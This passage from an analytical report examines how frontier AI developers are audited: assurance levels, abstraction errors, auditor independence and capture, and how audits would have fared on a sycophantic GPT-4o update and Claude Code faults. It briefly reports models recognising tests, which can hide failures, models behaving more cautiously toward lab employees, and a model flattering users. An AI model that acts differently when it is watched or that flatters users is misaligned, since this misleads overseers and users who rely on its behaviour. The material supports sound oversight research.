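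A developer can separate these explanations more directly by suppressing the model's internal signals linked to awareness of being tested, much as in an ablation, and running the same test again. If failures become more common, the model's recognition of the test was probably hiding them. The developer must have identified the right signals, though, and suppressing them may disturb other parts of the model's behaviour. Outsiders usually can't do this with closed models.

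### How the contract can shape the result

An audit can also mislead when the company and the model both behave as usual. Developers generally give auditors private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

Timing matters because deployed systems change often. For example, an audit of Claude Code from 11 to 15 April 2026 would have missed all three faults that Anthropic later described. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

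The contract may also cover the model but not its harness, or allow only a few queries. Godinot notes that if the company can choose the measure too, it may pick one on which its system does well, whether or not it means to mislead.

Letting the provider decide what to publish can distort the evidence even more. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and a company commissions five independent audits of 100 queries each. Each audit has about a 37% chance of finding no failures, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one will find none. If the company publishes only that audit, every number in the report will be correct, but readers will think the system is much more reliable than it is.

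Such a contract would permit what this example describes, but no developer is known to have done it. Some agreements do allow companies to redact findings or delay publication, but most contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often the terms have changed a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor and let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem.

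## How the auditing proposals compare

In 2020, before today's chatbots existed, Raji and colleagues described an internal process in which a company's own staff check a system before launch. Diakopoulos notes that they saw internal and external audits as complementary, but they left open how outsiders could confirm what the staff had found. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues divided auditing into three layers: the developer's governance, the model, and the applications that use it. Their scheme helps auditors decide where to look, but not how much evidence to collect or how far readers can rely on the result.

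### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by how much confidence they support. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are for developers whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its reasoning traces and can switch its safety filters on and off. This can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious failures of safeguards. It can't expose abilities that take skill to bring out, or a gap between the company's documents and its practice, because the auditor mostly accepts what the company says.
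- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and covers company practices as well. The auditor also sees output probabilities, samples of logs and records of past incidents and decisions, interviews staff across the company, and repeats some of its internal tests. This can reveal carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but not a problem outside the samples or a secret training run.
- AAL-3, high assurance, lasts for years. The auditor has white-box access to every model, monitors the company continuously and may examine anything. Most concealment should come to light, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself.
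- AAL-4, very high assurance, starts from the assumption that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the computing hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or a flaw that someone had built into the chips.

An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level does not mean the safeguards are good.

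Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

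The levels grade confidence in claims about safety and security, not the ability to explain a failure. Most of the methods Brundage and colleagues list for each level verify something, for example by repeating a test, attacking a safeguard or reviewing a decision. Their summary of the levels mentions inspecting training data only at AAL-4 and never mentions retraining a model without a suspect reward or dataset. An AAL-3 auditor could presumably ask for such an experiment but would depend on the developer to run it.

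### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer usually runs many versions of its models, so an auditor may approve the public chatbot without examining an internal tool that has wider permissions. The company may change the system prompt, filters or tools after the audit, or the auditor may have tested a configuration that users never get. Safe components can also make an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when a harness divides the work into many small steps. If a company protects its public product well but secures its stored weights poorly, a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

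To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit of analysis and to study its models, systems, governance and computing hardware together. This makes sense for a question such as whether a developer could lose control of a model, but it is less obviously right for ordinary product failures. An auditor with a fixed budget who studies the whole company has less time for each failure. One who studies only a support chatbot might find out sooner why it gives wrong refund advice.

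### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes. Auditors would review slow-changing parts, such as safety culture and incident-handling procedures, once or twice a year. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Automated tests would run continuously on the live product.

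A material change, such as a new model version, would suspend or downgrade an audit certificate until someone reviewed the system again. Aviation regulators and information security certifiers already do something similar, but their industries change more slowly. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material. Counting every edit to a system prompt might mean that a certificate for a frequently updated product never lasts a week. But if only new models count, a certificate for Grok would have stayed valid through the prompt change that made the chatbot talk about "white genocide".

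### Checking the predicted dates

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon.

They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. The report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

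Parts of AAL-2 appeared roughly on time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, so the assessment was not confined to a single public product. However, the assessment period was one month, and AAL-2 requires at least several months.

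METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which ran from August to October, came closer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The study also can't serve as an AAL-2 audit of Claude's behavior, because it was about research speed.

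The prediction for AAL-2 was therefore about right for access but too early for the full audit. By late 2026, developers were letting outsiders stay for months, interview staff and read internal documents. But AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors and standard methods, and Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

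Audits seem unlikely to reach AAL-3 by early 2027. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the long-term auditors AAL-3 describes in some ways, but OpenAI's assessors work on agreed subjects and stay for only weeks or months. Neither company has announced that it will let outsiders examine whatever they choose.

### How developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a more modest account, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), five months before Brundage and colleagues published theirs. It describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's own work by repeating tests or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance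 in biological weapons.

OpenAI gives examples of assessors using their own methods. Before launching GPT-5, it had outside teams test areas such as deception, offensive cybersecurity and how long the model could work alone.

The two proposals differ most over who controls the audit. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Brundage and colleagues would give auditors control over the measures and the scope. The Forum also recommends protecting training data and weights and giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, which would usually prevent assessors from tracing a failure to the data or the weights.

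The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges other limits. Reviewing documents shows how the developer intended a safeguard to work, but not how it performs under attack. The most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are trying to get past the safeguards. The Forum also says its account doesn't cover broader AI auditing or regulatory compliance, so it would be unfair to treat it as a complete plan for overseeing deployed systems. Still, a company that followed only this plan could leave out any question it didn't want to ask.

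### Monitoring, outsiders and the law

Other approaches depend less on the developer's invitation. Anyone who can query a service and define the failure can run the kind of continuous statistical monitoring that Vadlamani and colleagues propose. Outside researchers and users can find failures without defining them in advance. They also don't need the company's permission to publish, although its terms of use can hinder them. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers may fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for testing a model's safeguards, and recommend legal protection for good-faith testing.

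Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could uncover a missing test or a weak procedure, but most product failures would begin and end between two audits.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the time a model is in use. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must have independent evaluators assess their models, including after release. The requirement applies only if developers can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of the start of 2026.

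The table compares the proposals. The ratings for detection and attribution are inferences from the access and methods each one involves.

| | What auditors examine | Trigger | Access | Power to detect | Power to attribute | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system | Agreement with the developer | Queries, reasoning traces, some documents | Moderate | Low | Outside team, light rules |
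| AAL-2 | Several systems and company practice | Agreement; some continuous monitoring | Also output probabilities, log samples, decision records, interviews | High for carelessness, low for concealment | Moderate for prompts and software, low for training | Accredited outside team |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The whole company | Continuous | Nearly everything | High | Potentially high | Several outside teams |
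| Frontier Model Forum | Severe risks and safeguards | Developer's choice | Minimum necessary | Moderate for the chosen risks | Low | Outside team that the developer selects |
| Statistical monitoring | One measurable behaviour | Continuous | Queries or live traffic | High for a defined failure | Low | Depends on who runs it |
| Outside researchers and users | The public product | Curiosity or a complaint | Queries | High for common, visible failures | Low, except for open models | High |
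| Legal duties | The developer or its models | Yearly (Illinois); before and after release (EU Code) | "Appropriate" (EU Code) | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Outside auditor or evaluator |

### Would they have caught the sycophancy update?

None of these proposals was fully in operation when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, when Claude Code deteriorated, or when ChatGPT began to mention goblins, so we can only infer how each would have performed.

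Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery immediately, so an auditor could have done better only by finding it before the launch. Assessors following the Frontier Model Forum's plan would probably have missed it, because they concentrate on severe harms such as help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor would have had a better chance, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover emotional dependence on AI and psychosis that AI may induce, and flattery this common would have shown up in a short test. But an audit that began on launch day would have been too slow, since OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

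AAL-2 auditors, who compare a company's stated policies with its practice, might have noticed the missing sycophancy test before the update existed. If they had interviewed the Model Behavior team that April, they might also have heard the team's doubts.

A statistical monitor would have worked well if someone had thought to measure sycophancy. Suppose the company claims that at most 5% of answers are sycophantic, and the true rate after the update is 30%. In a betting test designed for that rate, each sycophantic answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 6 (0.30/0.05) and each acceptable one by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95). The auditor would reach the threshold of 20 after about ten answers on average.

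Explaining the flattery is harder. AAL-2 auditors could have used the decision records to explain why OpenAI launched the model despite its staff's doubts. But OpenAI would have had to run ablations of the training changes to explain why training made the model flattering, and none of the proposals requires a developer to run them.

### The Claude Code faults and the goblins

Auditors who tested Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong in March and April 2026, because the faults were in the products around the model. Approving Claude Code on that basis would have been a clear abstraction error. A safety audit might not have covered the faults either. Brundage and colleagues focus on unintended behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, and forgetfulness in a programming assistant might not qualify.

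Expiring certificates would have helped investigators explain the failures more than detect them. If an auditor had certified Claude Code on 1 March on condition that its default effort, handling of old reasoning and system prompt stayed the same, the certificate would have lapsed on 4 March, and renewed ones on 26 March and 16 April. Investigators could have compared those dates with the dates of complaints. But the lapse on 26 March would not have shown them that the change contained a bug, which Anthropic's own reviewers had missed. Other product updates might also have caused false alarms.

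An outside monitor would have needed to test the product itself, and it would have found the bug only if its tests resumed sessions left idle for more than an hour. It would have needed thousands of tasks to detect the 3% drop from the system prompt change. Ordinary users were better placed to notice the bug because they returned to idle sessions all the time.

Hardly any auditor would have searched for mentions of goblins, because they do no harm. An outside researcher could have found them by sending the same prompts to GPT-5.1 and an earlier model and comparing how often each word appeared, particularly with the Nerdy personality switched on. The researcher would have needed OpenAI's reward scores and training outputs to explain the mentions, and Brundage and colleagues do not include either in the access they list for AAL-2.

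The nearest existing arrangement is Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, whose access to checkpoints and training data could help answer such a question.

In each of these incidents the developer investigated itself, and an outside auditor could have checked its explanation. For example, an AAL-2 auditor could have compared Anthropic's account with its software records and asked how many evaluations the company had run before one showed a 3% drop.

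### Too few auditors

Critics doubt that enough people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues themselves estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations assessing frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. METR's 11-week study of one question at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks of work.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets an even higher standard. He told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. He also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since even a million documents can be useless to them.

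Brundage and colleagues reply that the field can grow by having organisations work together. A lead auditor could hire security testers, accountants, lawyers and biologists for parts of the work, and academics could train and qualify as auditors. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR. Brundage and colleagues think the existing talent could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but not at the highest.

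They also warn against requiring more audits than the field can perform well, which would encourage auditors to cut corners. Illinois's 2028 start date leaves some time to prepare. Legal liability is another obstacle. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine, so the threat of a lawsuit could make them refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, while keeping developers responsible for harm.

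### Who pays, and who decides on access

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The usual examples come from financial auditing, where Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had failed to stop large frauds. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the audit's result, but concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business.

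A common rule in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. This would be hard to follow in AI auditing, which has so few clients. A firm that earned the same amount from each developer would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and at least 11 to stay under 10%. The firm could also take other kinds of clients, or the money could come from insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund that a regulator controls. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

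Refusing payment makes an auditor only partly independent of the company it audits. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money from Anthropic for its 11-week assessment, only free use of the company's models, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to do the work. Companies can withhold that permission even from governments. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

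METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These criticisms are good evidence that METR doesn't simply rubber-stamp Anthropic's reports, but weaker evidence of how either organisation would behave if an unfavourable finding threatened a profitable launch.

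Friendship can compromise an auditor, just as money can. Chiodo expects evaluators to find it harder to criticize a company if they work in its offices and drink with its staff. In Krywko's article, the law professor Lilian Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if accountants' rules on personal relationships applied to them.

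Brundage and colleagues point to US banking and nuclear power, where regulators place their own people inside the institutions they supervise. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't send its supervisor away. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. OpenAI's pilot rules include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Such rules address conflicts from shares and future jobs much better than those from friendships.

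Working inside the company may affect what an auditor sees. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models' behaviour differed little on average, but they tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. An embedded evaluator whose account reveals their role might therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no indication that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems.

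### When the audit becomes a checklist

Once a company knows which tests it has to pass, it can improve its scores without making its models any safer. Written standards also take years to change, while models change within months. To address both problems, Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the general aims of an audit fixed while letting its methods change, keeping some tests secret from developers, and always including open-ended attempts to make the system fail.

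They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and an excessive focus on procedure, even after the reforms that created the US board.

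Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or refute them. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

A company can't treat a claim as a checklist item as easily as it can a fixed test, because the auditor can choose how to challenge the claim. But the company still chooses what to claim, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify. If OpenAI had claimed in April 2025 that at most 5% of ChatGPT's answers were sycophantic, an auditor could have tried to refute it. OpenAI's general instruction to avoid flattery did not specify how much flattery would count as a failure.
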